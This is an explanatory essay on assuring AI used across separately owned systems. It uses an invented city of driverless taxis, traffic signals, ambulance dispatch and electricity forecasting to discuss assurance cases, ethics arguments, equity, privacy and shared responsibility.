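# Assuring AI in systems of systems: ethics, equity, safety and privacy

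## AI assurance, systems of systems and the four requirements

AI assurance means examining an artificial intelligence (AI) system and giving other people good reason to be confident that it has the properties they require. A system of systems is an arrangement of systems that work together while each keeps its own purpose, owner and schedule of change. The internet is the usual example, and a city's transport is another. An organisation that puts AI into such an arrangement controls only part of it. An assurer can examine one system closely, find nothing wrong with it, and still learn little about what happens when it shares roads, data or electricity with the others. It is hard to determine whether confidence in each part adds up to confidence in the whole, and the answer may differ for ethical conduct, equitable outcomes, safety and privacy.

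*An Overview of AI Assurance for Transportation* (2024), a white paper from the US Department of Transportation, defines assurance as the techniques, activities and processes that evaluate and assure the expected properties of an AI component, or of a system containing one, throughout its life. Performance, safety and security come first among these properties. Fairness and privacy appear later, in a list of things to verify, and ethics appears only in one line of a diagram of a 2023 presidential order.

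The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the word "assurance" to accountancy and defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. Under the UK definition, a laboratory that tests a system thoroughly but files the results away has not finished, because buyers, regulators and the public still have no grounds for trust. Both definitions remain current. Buckley's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (2026), written for the trade association techUK, uses the same three verbs about energy, water and transport. ITS JPO's *Get AI-Ready*, the US department's web page for transport agencies, still lists the 2024 white paper while the department works on a fuller testing framework.

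### Testing, audit and certification

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three steps that people often conflate with assurance. Testing produces data about a system's behaviour under stated conditions, and evaluation judges those data against stated criteria. The decision to put the system into service then weighs the evaluation against need, cost and schedule, and typically belongs to someone outside the test organisation.

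An audit is a review against existing criteria. In the UK guidance, a compliance audit checks whether an organisation follows its own policies and the law, and a bias audit checks a system's inputs and outputs for unfair bias. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) treats auditing as one specialism within a wider assurance profession.

Certification is formal confirmation that something conforms to specified requirements. The roadmap considers certifying individual assurers and the processes they use, and accrediting the firms they work for, but leaves the certification of AI products out of scope. A taxi company could therefore hire a certified auditor who uses a certified method without the taxi itself being certified.

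### An invented city

In a hypothetical city, four organisations each run an AI system. A private company operates 400 driverless taxis. The city's transport department runs the traffic signals with a system that adjusts their timings using cameras and position reports from the taxis. An ambulance service uses a third system to rank emergency calls, choose vehicles and request green lights along the route. An electricity company uses a fourth to forecast demand. The company supplies power to the signals, the dispatch centre and the taxi depots, and it may cut back charging at the depots at peak hours. None of the four organisations can order another to change anything.

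The split in ownership is realistic. Yu, Hulse and Irshad (2024), in *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation*, the second white paper in the US department's series, observe that private firms make vehicles and that private or public operators are responsible for running them safely. Roads, signals and control centres belong to many separate providers, and policymakers are collectively responsible for safety across that infrastructure. This leaves an assurer with no particular person or body to send the findings to.

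### Claim, argument and evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim in a stated context. The international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), also bases it on claims supported by arguments and evidence. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which concerns a computer model of UK airspace, adds some smaller parts, the most useful of which is a place to record assumptions. A small case for the taxi company might run as follows.

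- Claim: in the central service area, taxis running driving software version 40 fail to clear the way for an ambulance with its siren on in fewer than 1 in 100 encounters.
- Evidence: 600 trials with a real ambulance on streets in that area, without a failure.
- Argument: if the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of 600 clean trials would be (1 − *p*)^600. That chance drops below 5% once *p* passes about 0.5%, so the trials support a rate under 0.5% with 95% confidence, which is well inside the claim.
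- Assumptions: the trials are independent of one another, they cover the same mix of streets, traffic and weather as ordinary service, and ambulances in service use the same siren.

According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a top-level claim should identify the software version, the tasks, the operating conditions and the acceptable risk, among other things. The claim "The taxis are safe around ambulances" specifies none of these, so no number of trials could confirm or refute it.

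Suppose the ambulance service buys a new siren with a different sound. The arithmetic is still right and the taxi company hasn't changed its code, but the 600 trials no longer support the claim, because one of its assumptions depended on another organisation.

Richard and colleagues describe three ways an assurance case can go wrong. It can lack evidence for its claims, which gives confidence with no basis. It can have evidence but no claims, so that testing is unfocused and produces data that satisfy a procedure without informing anyone's judgement. Or it can have both but no sound argument connecting them, which gives only the appearance of assurance. The siren problem is of this third kind. In a review of 240 documented testing practices, they also found eight assumptions that established methods make about the thing under test. They argue that agentic AI (systems that pursue goals over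 many steps, using tools and memory) weakens all eight, and that this damages the argument but leaves the claims and evidence intact. They write about military settings, but the siren problem is not a military one.

The independence assumption can also fail in a way that is harder to notice. The 600 trials might be 60 situations, each run ten times with the same ambulance, driver and stretch of road. If the repeats add almost no information, the effective number of trials is nearer 60, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 5%, and the evidence no longer supports the claim. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence in this way without checking for dependence and common causes.

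*LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes how larger cases stack these units, with a supported lower claim serving as evidence for a higher one. A claim that ambulances get through the city would rest on claims by all four organisations. If each writes its own case, nobody may notice that the taxi company assumes the signals are right while the transport department assumes the taxis' position reports are right. Laying out each case correctly does not prevent this. An earlier edition of the IEEE standard on assurance-case structure required a claim, an argument, evidence and explicit assumptions, but set no requirement for their quality.

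### Assurance before, during and after something goes wrong

U.S. DOT divides assurance work by when it happens. In design time assurance, which covers development, engineers analyse, test and simulate the model and its data, check the model again after compiling it, and put the results into a structured argument that the system meets safety and performance goals set in advance. The 600 siren trials are part of design time assurance.

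Operation time assurance deals with the faults, uncertainties and unexpected situations that design work could not resolve. Monitors check the running system for breaches of its requirements, and safety guards permit only safe functions. Engineers call a common form of this "runtime assurance". For the siren claim, the taxi company might log every time an ambulance came within 30 metres and the taxi failed to move. If someone at the company reads the log, a cluster of these entries would reveal the new siren within days.

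Contingency management is the last resort for failures that neither the AI nor its assurance can handle. The system reduces or ends its service. For example, a road vehicle might make an emergency stop, or an aircraft might make a contingency landing.

Yu and colleagues apply the same timeline to handling risk. Designers can add redundancy or eliminate the mechanism that fails, while operators can take a system offline, avoid hazardous missions or carry out maintenance. Yu and colleagues also note that a safeguard may bring new risks when it fails, and that these should be weighed along with the risk it reduces.

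In the invented city, a safeguard can cause harm by working as designed. Suppose a power cut darkens the signals across one district. The taxis there cannot tell who has priority at the next junction, so each follows its contingency plan and stops at the kerb, or in the lane if no kerb is free. This is sensible for one taxi, but if eighty do it within ten minutes, they block the streets that ambulances need. The streets could be blocked even if the taxi company's assurance case were sound at all three layers. U.S. DOT lists assessing automated systems "and their ecosystems" as a use of assurance, but the three layers apply to an AI component or the system around it, and the framework does not assign anyone to assure the ecosystem.

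### What a system of systems takes away from an assurer

By the ordinary definition, almost anything is a system of systems. For example, a personal computer contains a disk drive, which is itself a system. To identify the cases in which engineers have to work differently, *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) sets two criteria. The components must be able to do useful work on their own if separated (operational independence), and they must actually run on their own, with separate acquisition and management, while they are part of the arrangement (managerial independence). An air defence network without a single commander or purchaser qualifies, but a missile does not, however complicated it is, because its motor does not operate independently.

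*Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an entry in the systems engineering profession's online body of knowledge (SEBoK), attributes five characteristics to Maier, adding evolutionary development, emergent behaviour and geographic distribution to the original pair. Each of the five removes something that an assurer of a single system can normally rely on.

Managerial independence means that no single organisation owns the whole system of systems. In an ordinary project, one organisation can grant access, pay for tests, order a repair and sign the top-level claim. In the city, the taxi company can do these things only for its taxis, not for the signals. SEBoK notes that there may be no funding or authority to test the whole. The problem exists even inside one organisation. Buckley's first area for attention at UK infrastructure operators is establishing who owns AI risk end to end.

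When systems are operationally independent, the assurer no longer has a fixed boundary. The ambulance service also covers villages outside the city, the electricity company also supplies a steelworks, and both would keep operating without the taxis. Each system serves purposes that the operators of the others know little about. One consequence, according to SEBoK, is a mismatch in understanding when one system uses data that another produced for a different context. For example, a signal controller may report a road as clear because traffic is moving at 20 kilometres an hour, but an ambulance crew would not consider that road clear.

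Evolutionary development means there is no stable version to assess. Suppose the taxis get new software every two weeks, the electricity company changes its forecasting model monthly, the dispatch system changes quarterly and the signals change once a year. That makes 43 changes a year, or one every eight or nine days. A three-week test of all four together would span at least one taxi update, so it could not describe a single configuration. SEBoK calls traditional end-to-end testing under such conditions difficult if not impossible, and the cost of repeating it after every change prohibitive. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) places the problem in the assurance case itself, which traditionally assumes a fairly stable product, fairly stable evidence and a change process that people manage. AI-mediated systems strain all three assumptions.

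Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole that arises from interaction between the parts and is found in none of them alone. It means that engineers can no longer infer how the whole will behave from how the parts behave, which is the most serious loss of the five. Suppose the taxis choose streets with long green phases, and the signals lengthen green phases on streets where they detect many taxis. Each system meets its specification, but together they send the traffic of half a district down one road, the one that leads to the hospital. According to SEBoK, such effects can appear even when engineers understand every constituent system well, and Richard and colleagues add that some are hard to attribute to any one component. Four systems form six pairs, four threesomes and one foursome, so unexpected behaviour could arise in eleven combinations, none of which has an owner.

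Of the characteristics associated with systems of systems, geographic distribution causes the least difficulty for assurance. Maier rejected it as a criterion because a network of independent defences can fit on one ship, and held that distance mainly limits how closely engineers can couple the parts. However, an assurer of a distributed system cannot watch everything from one place and has to reconstruct events from logs whose clocks may not be synchronised.

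This still leaves the interfaces to work with. Maier argued that they are the only architecture a system has when its components are independent, and repeated an older engineering maxim that the greatest leverage and the greatest dangers are both found there. The four organisations will never design their systems together, but they must agree on the format of a request for a green light.

### Four types of arrangement

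How much an assurer can recover depends on who holds authority. Maier's paper describes three types of system of systems: directed, collaborative and virtual. SEBoK adds a fourth, acknowledged, and cites Dahmann and Baldwin (2008) alongside Maier.

| Type | Who sets the purpose | How a constituent system changes | What it would look like in the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | A central manager | The manager orders it | One authority runs all four systems and can overrule each |
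| Acknowledged | A designated manager with recognised objectives and resources | Its owner agrees to it | A coordinator has a budget and a plan, but no power to command |
| Collaborative | The participants, by agreement | Its owner volunteers, or fears that the main players will refuse service | The ambulance service and the transport department settle how to request green lights |
| Virtual | Nobody | Its owner has private reasons | Taxi charging and electricity forecasting affect each other with no common aim |

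According to SEBoK, real systems of systems mix the types and change from one to another over time. The invented city is partly collaborative and partly virtual. Maier classified the intelligent transport systems that American planners were designing in the 1990s the same way. He expected highway control to stay public, vehicle purchases to stay private, and drivers to share their data only if they chose to.

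If builders mistake a collaborative arrangement for a directed one, Maier warned, they will have less control than they believe and will count on cooperation across administrative boundaries that does not reliably happen. He saw a related mistake in the International Space Station. Its parts came from separate national agencies but depended on one another so tightly that none of the others could fly without one Russian component, and the organisation in charge had limited influence over whether Russia would deliver it. The taxi company in the siren case makes the same mistake on a smaller scale when it assumes that ambulances will keep their siren, because it treats the ambulance service as a subordinate that would ask before changing it.

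### Four requirements, as principles and as claims

Public bodies and industry groups mostly state what they want from AI as principles. *AI Principles* (2024), from the transport technology association ITS America, treats equity, safety and data privacy as separate issues, and the UK government's five principles include safety and fairness. A principle gives only a general direction, so an assurer needs a claim that could turn out to be false, with a quantity, a limit and the people or period it covers. Somebody has to choose these, and people can accept the principle but disagree with the choice.

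The principle of ethical conduct is that those who run the systems can justify what they do to the people affected, and answer for it when they cannot. One claim for the city would be that, when a resident complains of harm involving any of the four systems, the organisations can identify from their records within ten working days who made or delegated the decision, and the resident gets a review by someone with the power to change the outcome. This claim covers accountability and redress but leaves out other ethical questions that records cannot settle, such as whether the city should have driverless taxis at all.

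The safety principle is that the systems should not injure people or damage property. Yu and colleagues define a hazard as a condition that could lead to harm, risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and safety as the determination that the risks meet the requirements on allowable probabilities. Safety in this sense never means zero risk. Using these definitions, a claim might be that during a power cut of up to one hour, fewer than 1 in 1,000 ambulance journeys are delayed by more than three minutes. This claim involves all four organisations, and none of them could establish it alone.

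Equity is the fair distribution of benefits, burdens and risks among the people whom a system affects. An equity claim could be that, over a year, the median time from emergency call to ambulance arrival in any district is no more than two minutes longer than in the city as a whole. Equity is easy to confuse with two narrower measures that apply to the decisions of a single system. Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for the purposes of the task receive similar treatment. Group fairness requires that a chosen statistic, such as an error rate, be equal across groups.

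The city could satisfy both measures and still be inequitable. Suppose the dispatch system gives two callers with the same symptoms the same priority wherever they live, and misranks 4% of urgent calls in the north and 4% in the south. A bias audit would rightly pass it. But the signals that accept requests for green lights are mostly in the north, and the electricity company's cheap charging hours draw taxis to depots in the south, where they fill the streets. As a result, ambulances reach northern callers in seven minutes and southern callers in eleven. The causes lie outside the dispatch system that the auditor examined. The most likely remedy, stationing more ambulances in the south, would deliberately treat the two districts differently. In 2024 the UK government described most bias audits as measuring purely technical or statistical notions of fairness, and such audits would miss this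 gap.

The principle of privacy is that taking part in a service should not expose more about people than the service justifies. One way to make this checkable is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. The claim would set a yearly budget, ε, for everything the four organisations release between them. With ε = 1, adding or removing one resident's records could change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*, about 2.7. The budget would be shared because separate releases can be combined to identify people. If the taxi company published trips without names and the ambulance service published incident times without addresses, a neighbour with both files could still work out who went to hospital on Tuesday night.

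The privacy claim also makes the equity claim harder to investigate. To find out why southern callers wait longer, an investigator would want to join the ambulance, signal and taxi records for the same journeys, but a privacy budget exists to restrict that combination of data.

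## Building a case for ethical conduct when several organisations share control

In the invented city, the equity and privacy claims conflict when the slow ambulances are investigated, so the four organisations must weaken one of them somewhat. Testing cannot determine which, because that depends on what the organisations owe the residents.

Assurers handle such questions with structured arguments, which record the facts and value judgements a conclusion depends on so that someone who disagrees can find the step they dispute. A good argument can show that people reasoned carefully about a decision. It is much weaker evidence that the systems will behave as those people expect. An argument contains no new observations, so support for that claim has to come from tests and monitoring.

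### The principles-based ethics argument

Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, kept the form of the safety engineers' assurance case but replaced its top-level claim with the claim that using a particular system, for its intended purpose and in its intended setting, will be ethically acceptable. Drawing on the social contract tradition in philosophy, they count a use as acceptable if nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system. For example, an objection to driverless taxis from residents who bear all the danger and get nothing in return would defeat the claim, but an objection from residents who would oppose the taxis whatever they did would not be enough.

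The top claim rests on four principles from medical ethics. Beneficence means that the system should benefit the people it affects. Non-maleficence means that it should not cause them unjustified harm, and respect for autonomy means that they should keep some control over their own lives. Justice, which has priority, means that the benefits, remaining risks and constraints on autonomy should be distributed equitably. Transparency supports these principles by giving people the information they need to judge the other claims. Porter and colleagues chose the four partly because non-philosophers have found them usable in medicine, but do not consider them the only suitable principles.

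The worked example is an imagined robo-taxi service in a city centre. The team building the case first lists the groups that might benefit: passengers, pedestrians and residents, workers, the manufacturer, the operator and the city council. For each group, it records in a benefits matrix the kind of benefit, how likely it is, how much it matters to that group, and how someone will check that it continues. The team needs measurements to estimate how likely a benefit is, and may need to ask people how much it matters to them.

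A second matrix lists the risks that remain after the team has applied its controls. It covers injury, stress, invasion of privacy by the taxis' cameras, bias against pedestrians who are under-represented in the training data, and lost income for human taxi drivers. Porter and colleagues treat safety as part of ethics, so the usual safety work fits inside this matrix and doesn't need a separate case.

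A third matrix covers constraints on autonomy, mostly for people close to the system. The team considers whether the taxis nudge or mislead anyone, whether people have consented, and whether someone can physically stop a taxi that malfunctions. It also considers whether the taxis respond to what people care about. A lone passenger at night, for example, might not want the taxi to stop for a drunken stag party. Where individual consent is impractical, a trusted regulator may give it on people's behalf.

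The justice argument then uses all three matrices. The team looks for groups in an unacceptable position, such as those that bear risk without any benefit, or receive very little benefit and no compensation. It can try to fix this by changing the taxis, the service or the streets. If nothing works, the paper's working assumption is that deployment would not be ethically acceptable. Next, the team checks whether the service would entrench an existing inequality, for instance by forcing poorer residents to travel further to find an affordable ride.

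Specialists and the affected groups, or their representatives, then discuss what remains, using a procedure called reflective equilibrium, popularised by the philosopher John Rawls. Participants move back and forth between their intuitions about the case, ethical principles, and technical, financial and legal facts, proposing adjustments until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. In the robo-taxi example, agreement might depend on retraining for human drivers, privacy guarantees from the operator, and a promise by the council to publish air-quality data and reconsider the service if pollution exceeds an agreed limit.

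The procedure therefore treats a trade-off as justified when the people who bear it consent to it, subject to certain changes, so nobody has to convert a minute of waiting into a sum of money. However, two competent teams could reach different agreements from the same matrices, and the pattern gives no way to tell which team, if either, made a mistake.

Porter and colleagues acknowledge that their conceptual model does not specify how to carry out the analysis at each stage, and that measuring psychological harm, privacy invasion and economic exclusion remains an open problem. Their example also does not distinguish the safety of individual vehicles from the safety of traffic as a whole, and that distinction accounts for most of the difficulty in the invented city.

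### Ethical, system and model claims in one case

An ethics case can be sound about values but still misunderstand how the system works. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, tried to address this by connecting the principles-based argument to three others. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". Balanced means that pursuing safety does not unjustifiably compromise values such as fairness and autonomy. Integrated means that ethical, social and technical claims can be used to refine one another, and grounded means that work on the model is connected to established safety practice.

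The ethics argument covers the trade-offs. A system safety argument covers the hazards of the vehicle or procedure that contains the AI, along with controls such as redundancy, monitoring and human oversight. Below these, the form of the argument depends on the type of model. For a model trained for one purpose, such as recognising pedestrians, the argument covers its training data, test data and safety requirements. For a general-purpose model, the evidence comes from capability evaluations, independent audits and attempts by testers to make it misbehave.

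Their example of integration is a system that suggests treatments for sepsis in intensive care. One clinical risk is that it recommends a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. This risk gives the engineers a technical objective, to penalise the model in training whenever it makes that recommendation. If doctors later revise the clinical claim, the engineers can trace which part of the training the change affects.

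The same thread would help with the siren in the invented city. The ethical claim is that callers should not bear an unfair share of delay. The system-level claim is that taxis should clear the way for ambulances, and the model-level claim is that a detector should recognise the siren at a stated distance. A new siren breaks the model-level claim. If the case links all three claims, an assurer could trace the break up to the ethical claim and see that it has lost some of its support, which a test report on the detector would not show.

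Habli and colleagues call the BIG argument a whole-system approach, but their examples of a wider system are things like an autonomous vehicle, which one organisation could own. The argument connects the levels of a system very well but does much less to connect different owners. One of their points still applies when there are several owners. The claim that a general-purpose model could help a novice to build a biological weapon mixes a fact about the model with facts about the novice's intentions and access to materials, and Habli and colleagues want the argument to separate these facts. By separating them, an assurer would also find out which organisation can vouch for each one.

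### Fairness over the life of a system, or users' requirements

Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024) built a case for fairness alone in *Fair by design*. They object that fair-AI researchers reduce fairness to a statistic and measure it only for the person who receives a prediction, at around the time of release. A developer can meet such a statistic on paper, for example by writing a rule that the software must select one woman for every man. The choice of statistic is also contestable, since the same system can be fair by one statistic and unfair by another.

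The method breaks the claim "this system is fair" into narrower claims until each one rests on evidence a lay reader can follow. The claims cover twelve stages, from planning the project to updating or withdrawing the model. The evidence can be an error rate or meeting minutes that show who took part in the design. The example is a system that warns clinicians when a patient with type 2 diabetes is at high risk of hypertension. It also covers fairness to the clinicians, who might lose skills or patients' trust.

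In this example, the developers selected 42,000 of 476,000 patient records and used the 20 measurements that appeared most often. Even if a test found equal error rates across groups within the 42,000, it would not show whether the other 434,000 patients were poorer, sicker or less likely to have had blood tests. Someone has to ask about these differences while the data are being chosen. Kaas and colleagues present their list of fairness claims as a proof of concept, and it is not exhaustive.

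Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, start from users' requirements, then collect evidence and have experts validate it. Their five steps are to identify stakeholders, model how they depend on one another, detail the goals, apply a hazard-analysis method from safety engineering, and write the assurance case. The approach's strength is its specificity. For example, one loss they list is the loss of the ability to explain a decision. A corresponding hazard is a wrong explanation, and one possible cause is unsuitable data. They therefore require that the data used to check explanations should resemble the system's real inputs, and they assign a test to this requirement. A validator returns unsatisfactory answers to the supplier until they pass, and a regulator then checks the result.

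E-LENS was applied to software that shortlists job applicants. The account describes the procedure but gives no measurements of bias or explanation quality, so it shows that people can follow the steps but not that the shortlists became fairer.

E-LENS also defines users too narrowly. Zhou and Chen define them as people who rely on the AI to inform their decisions, which in recruitment means the recruiter. Applicants have no category of their own among the seven stakeholder groups. They would have to come under the general public, which may read the finished case but is left out of the model of dependencies. In the city example, the dispatcher would be a user but the person having a heart attack would not. The principles-based argument starts with everyone affected, so it is the better frame when several organisations share control. E-LENS could still supply precise requirements within it,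 and the lifecycle method of *Fair by design* could strengthen the part on equity.

### The city's case, group by group

Suppose the four organisations agree to write one ethics case using the principles-based pattern. A small part of their combined matrices might look like this.

| Group | Benefit | Remaining risk | Constraint on autonomy | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi passengers | Cheaper and easier travel | Collision, or being stranded in a power cut | Software chooses the route | Taxi company |
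| Emergency callers in the north | An ambulance in seven minutes | A misranked call | No choice of ambulance service | Ambulance service and transport department |
| Emergency callers in the south | An ambulance in eleven minutes | A misranked call and four more minutes of waiting | No choice of ambulance service | All four organisations, in pieces |
| Human taxi drivers | Little or none | Lost income | No say in the decision | Nobody, unless someone asks the drivers |

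Some claims are clearly one organisation's responsibility to support. For example, the taxi company can show that passengers are able to stop the car, and the ambulance service can show that it misranks urgent calls equally often in both districts. Each can commission the tests, open its records and fix any problems it finds.

The four extra minutes have no such owner. Suppose the shortage of priority signals in the south causes two of them, and crowding by taxis on their way to charge causes the other two. The crowding occurs only because the electricity company makes charging cheap at certain hours and the taxi company sends its cars to the depots at those hours. If either company changed its practice, those two minutes would disappear, so they can't be divided into a separate share for each company.

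No single organisation is responsible for justice either, and the pattern's result depends on which systems the case covers. In a case about the taxi service alone, a resident of the south who never uses a taxi bears a risk and gets no benefit, so the service fails the check on unacceptable positions. In a case about all four systems, the same resident also gets electricity and an ambulance service, and so no longer bears only risk. Widening the boundary reveals the delay, but it also lets the benefits of one system hide the burdens of another. The joint case would therefore need two checks, one of each system's contribution and one of the total.

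Consent raises a similar difficulty. A resident may have agreed to let the taxi company record trips and the ambulance service record emergencies. Neither agreement covers what somebody could learn by combining the records, so neither organisation can show that the resident agreed to that.

### The problem of many hands

Suppose a man in the south dies after waiting eleven minutes for an ambulance. Each organisation truthfully explains what it did. The transport department fitted the new signals first where there were most accidents. The electricity company set its prices to avoid overloading the network, and the taxi company charged its cars when power was cheap. The ambulance service ranked the call correctly and sent the nearest vehicle. This is an example of the problem of many hands, in which everyone contributes to a harm and no one is clearly answerable for it.

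The usual test of responsibility is whether the harm would have happened if a party had acted differently. In this case the result depends on how long the man could have survived without help, even though the conduct of all four organisations is the same either way. If he would have survived a nine-minute wait, the transport department, the taxi company and the electricity company could each have saved him alone by shortening the wait by two minutes. If he needed help within seven minutes, none of the three could have saved him alone, and each can truthfully say that he would have died anyway.

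The man's family wants a review of the whole outcome, but the four people who made the decision each have power over only one part of it. Better records would not solve this, because the organisations could easily name all four within the city's ten-day deadline.

An obvious remedy is to make one body, say the transport department, the lead organisation. It could maintain the joint matrices, convene the discussions and pay for signals in the south. This would move the city towards an acknowledged arrangement, in which the lead still could not command the others. The department could therefore become what Porter and colleagues call a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for things over which it has little control. They apply the term to the occupants of a robo-taxi, but a lead organisation with duties and no powers would be in the same position.

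Another remedy is to link the organisations' cases. The notation that Porter and colleagues use lets a claim in one module refer to a claim in another, a feature engineers first developed for aircraft electronics. The taxi company could cite the ambulance service's claim that it will keep its present siren and give three months' notice of any change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) has a separate category for claims that hold only under specific constraints, and most of the city's claims would belong in it. Links would also expose the circular assumptions between the taxi company and the transport department.

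However, a linked case needs owners willing to share their arguments with one another. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that customers of the most advanced AI models would benefit from a safety case for the model, which they could build into their own. Developers do not currently supply one. If the ambulance service's dispatch system used such a model, the service's case would rest on a safety argument that it did not have and could not produce itself.

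The organisations could also allocate responsibility explicitly, before anything goes wrong. Porter and colleagues left responsibility out of their pattern because it involves distinct methods, particularly legal ones, but they envisage a separate responsibility argument that would connect to the pattern. For the city, such an argument might establish that the transport department monitors the gap between districts, that the taxi company must change its charging hours if the gap passes three minutes for a month, and that all four organisations pay into a compensation fund. It would settle in advance who has to act and who has to answer to the man's family, but not who was to blame for his death. This seems the most important remedy, because without it a lead organisation has nothing to enforce and linked cases only document the gap.

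### Bias and narrow boundaries

Bloomfield and Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases, but they think people use them with too little scepticism. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they identify complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance. For example, a team that sets out to argue that its taxis are acceptable will tend to collect reasons that support that conclusion.

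One of their replies is to judge evidence by how well it separates a claim from its rivals. Consider the 600 clean siren trials again. Let *A* be the claim that the taxis recognise ambulance sirens in general, and *B* the claim that they recognise only the siren in the trials. Bayes' rule gives

P(*A* | trials) / P(*B* | trials) = [P(trials | *A*) / P(trials | *B*)] × [P(*A*) / P(*B*)].

The 600 clean trials are about equally likely under both claims, so the bracketed fraction containing the trials is close to 1. The trials therefore barely change the relative odds of *A* and *B*. They are strong evidence that the taxis can detect the siren used in them, but are almost no help in judging whether the taxis can detect a new one.

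Bloomfield and Rushby also want the case to include "defeaters", which are explicit doubts that anyone can attach to any step, such as "the ambulance service may change its siren". The team must refute each doubt or accept it as a remaining risk, and the doubt stays on file for later reviewers. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend counter-cases, which are arguments for the opposite conclusion.

They consider an argument finished only when nobody can conceive of new information that would change the judgement. Porter and colleagues claim less, and describe their pattern as giving reasons that later information could defeat. The weaker standard seems right for ethical claims, because it is very easy to conceive of residents coming to care about something that nobody had thought of.

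Defeaters work only within the boundary that the team has drawn, and Bloomfield and Rushby name narrow boundaries as a cause of failure in complex systems. They report no accidents of modern aircraft caused by software that failed to meet its specification. They attribute the failures to the earlier step of checking that the safety requirements cover all of the hazards. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, for example, the requirements did not address the failure of a single sensor. By analogy, the city's four organisations could each verify their own systems perfectly while a fatal hazard was missing from all of their requirements.

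### Paper safety and the Nimrod Review

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people aboard died. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case, a Ministry of Defence team had managed the work, and QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review (2009) criticised all three. Each had been in a position to catch the errors in the safety case, but may have felt safer than it should have because the other two were involved.

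Habli and colleagues accept that a safety case can degenerate into bureaucratic paperwork, but reply that the approach is a way of thinking together about safety and that the written report is only part of it. This is probably true, but it makes the method hard to test, since a defender can always blame a failure on the wrong mindset. More damagingly, they concede that there is still no robust evidence that safety cases work as a way of regulating, and that organisations adopt them because they look sensible. British industry has used them since 1965, when the nuclear sector adopted them after the Windscale fire.

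Ethics cases have a much shorter track record, but Porter and colleagues did set out criteria for success: teams can complete a case in practice, the work uncovers issues that other methods miss, and it leads to concrete changes that make the outcome more equitable. Evaluators could check all three in a real city.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise the safety cases that researchers have proposed for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They argue that too many of these cases justify a release after development is over, on the grounds that tests found nothing dangerous. The main reason to trust an aircraft engine, by comparison, is the series of design decisions made before engineers test it by firing birds at it. One work they criticise is *Safety Cases* (2024), which lists sixteen arguments that a developer might combine.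 In its own ratings, none of the arguments it charts earns full marks for practicality, strength and suitability for very powerful systems.

Feakins and colleagues also answer the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who worries that writing safety cases damages researchers' thinking and would rather they gathered evidence. They reply that a proper case is a way of gathering evidence about risk, from the start of development until the system is retired. This is convincing for a single developer, but less so for the city, where the signals were in place years before the taxis arrived and a joint argument cannot influence their design. A joint case will always begin late for some of its parts, but the organisations can start it before they connect the systems and reopen it when one of them changes something that another depends on.

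A second tension is between the city's linked cases, which divide the argument by owner, and Feakins and colleagues' objection to separate cases for separate stages of a model's development. They object because the stages affect one another and a divided case obscures the whole. The city has little choice, since no organisation can see into all four systems. But the objection is a good reason to have somebody argue the top-level claim directly, rather than treat it as proved once all four modules are complete.

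Barrett and colleagues raise a newer worry, that a case can now be coherent without anyone understanding it. A well-made case used to show that its writers understood the system, but decisions are now under more time pressure and AI produces more of the documents. They propose that the person who makes the decision should write a short assurance case about their own understanding. It would cover the decision, how others have framed it, the system in its setting, and the safety argument, with evidence that the person can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise each of them. They tried the method on a fictional robotics company considering an AI coding agent. They devised suitable tests but have not yet given them to a decision-maker. In the city, it isn't obvious who should be tested, because four officials might each understand only a quarter of the arrangement, and the deaths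 would come from how the four parts interact.

### Who chooses the values

Even with these improvements, someone still has to decide what counts as fair, and may do so without noticing by choosing what to compare. The city's equity claim allows each district to be at most two minutes worse than the city as a whole. Suppose half of the calls come from the north and half from the south, and times are spread evenly around medians of seven minutes in the north and eleven in the south. The median for the whole city is then nine minutes, so the south is exactly two minutes worse and the claim passes. If the south were compared with the north instead, the gap would be four minutes and the claim would fail.

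The choice of which groups to consider matters as much. Porter and colleagues ask whether a case should include the people who mine the raw materials, or people not yet born. A short list keeps the work manageable but can become what they call "wilful myopia". Even a simple safety limit involves this kind of choice. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the tolerability of risk as a social and political question, and note that a death caused by an autonomous vehicle has been judged a hundred times less tolerable than one caused by a human driver.

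Porter and colleagues propose a fair procedure, with adequate representation for the most vulnerable groups and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to stop the powerful from dominating. They considered Rawls's idea that people should reason as if they did not know their own place in society, but judged it less practical than holding participants to a shared aim. Bloomfield and Rushby instead suggest letting people write several cases that are equally sound technically but start from different values. The residents of the south could then publish their own case, with the north as the comparison. It would use the same ambulance records as the official case but reach the opposite conclusion, and anyone could trace the disagreement to a single line.

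That would be better than a disagreement nobody can locate, but it would not give the southern residents a way to win it. The taxi company can refuse to share its data or leave the discussions, so the others would have to make concessions to keep it there. People who might one day need an ambulance have nothing comparable to withhold, so their protection depends on whether the procedure lets their representatives vote or only speak.

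## Finding unsafe interactions before deployment

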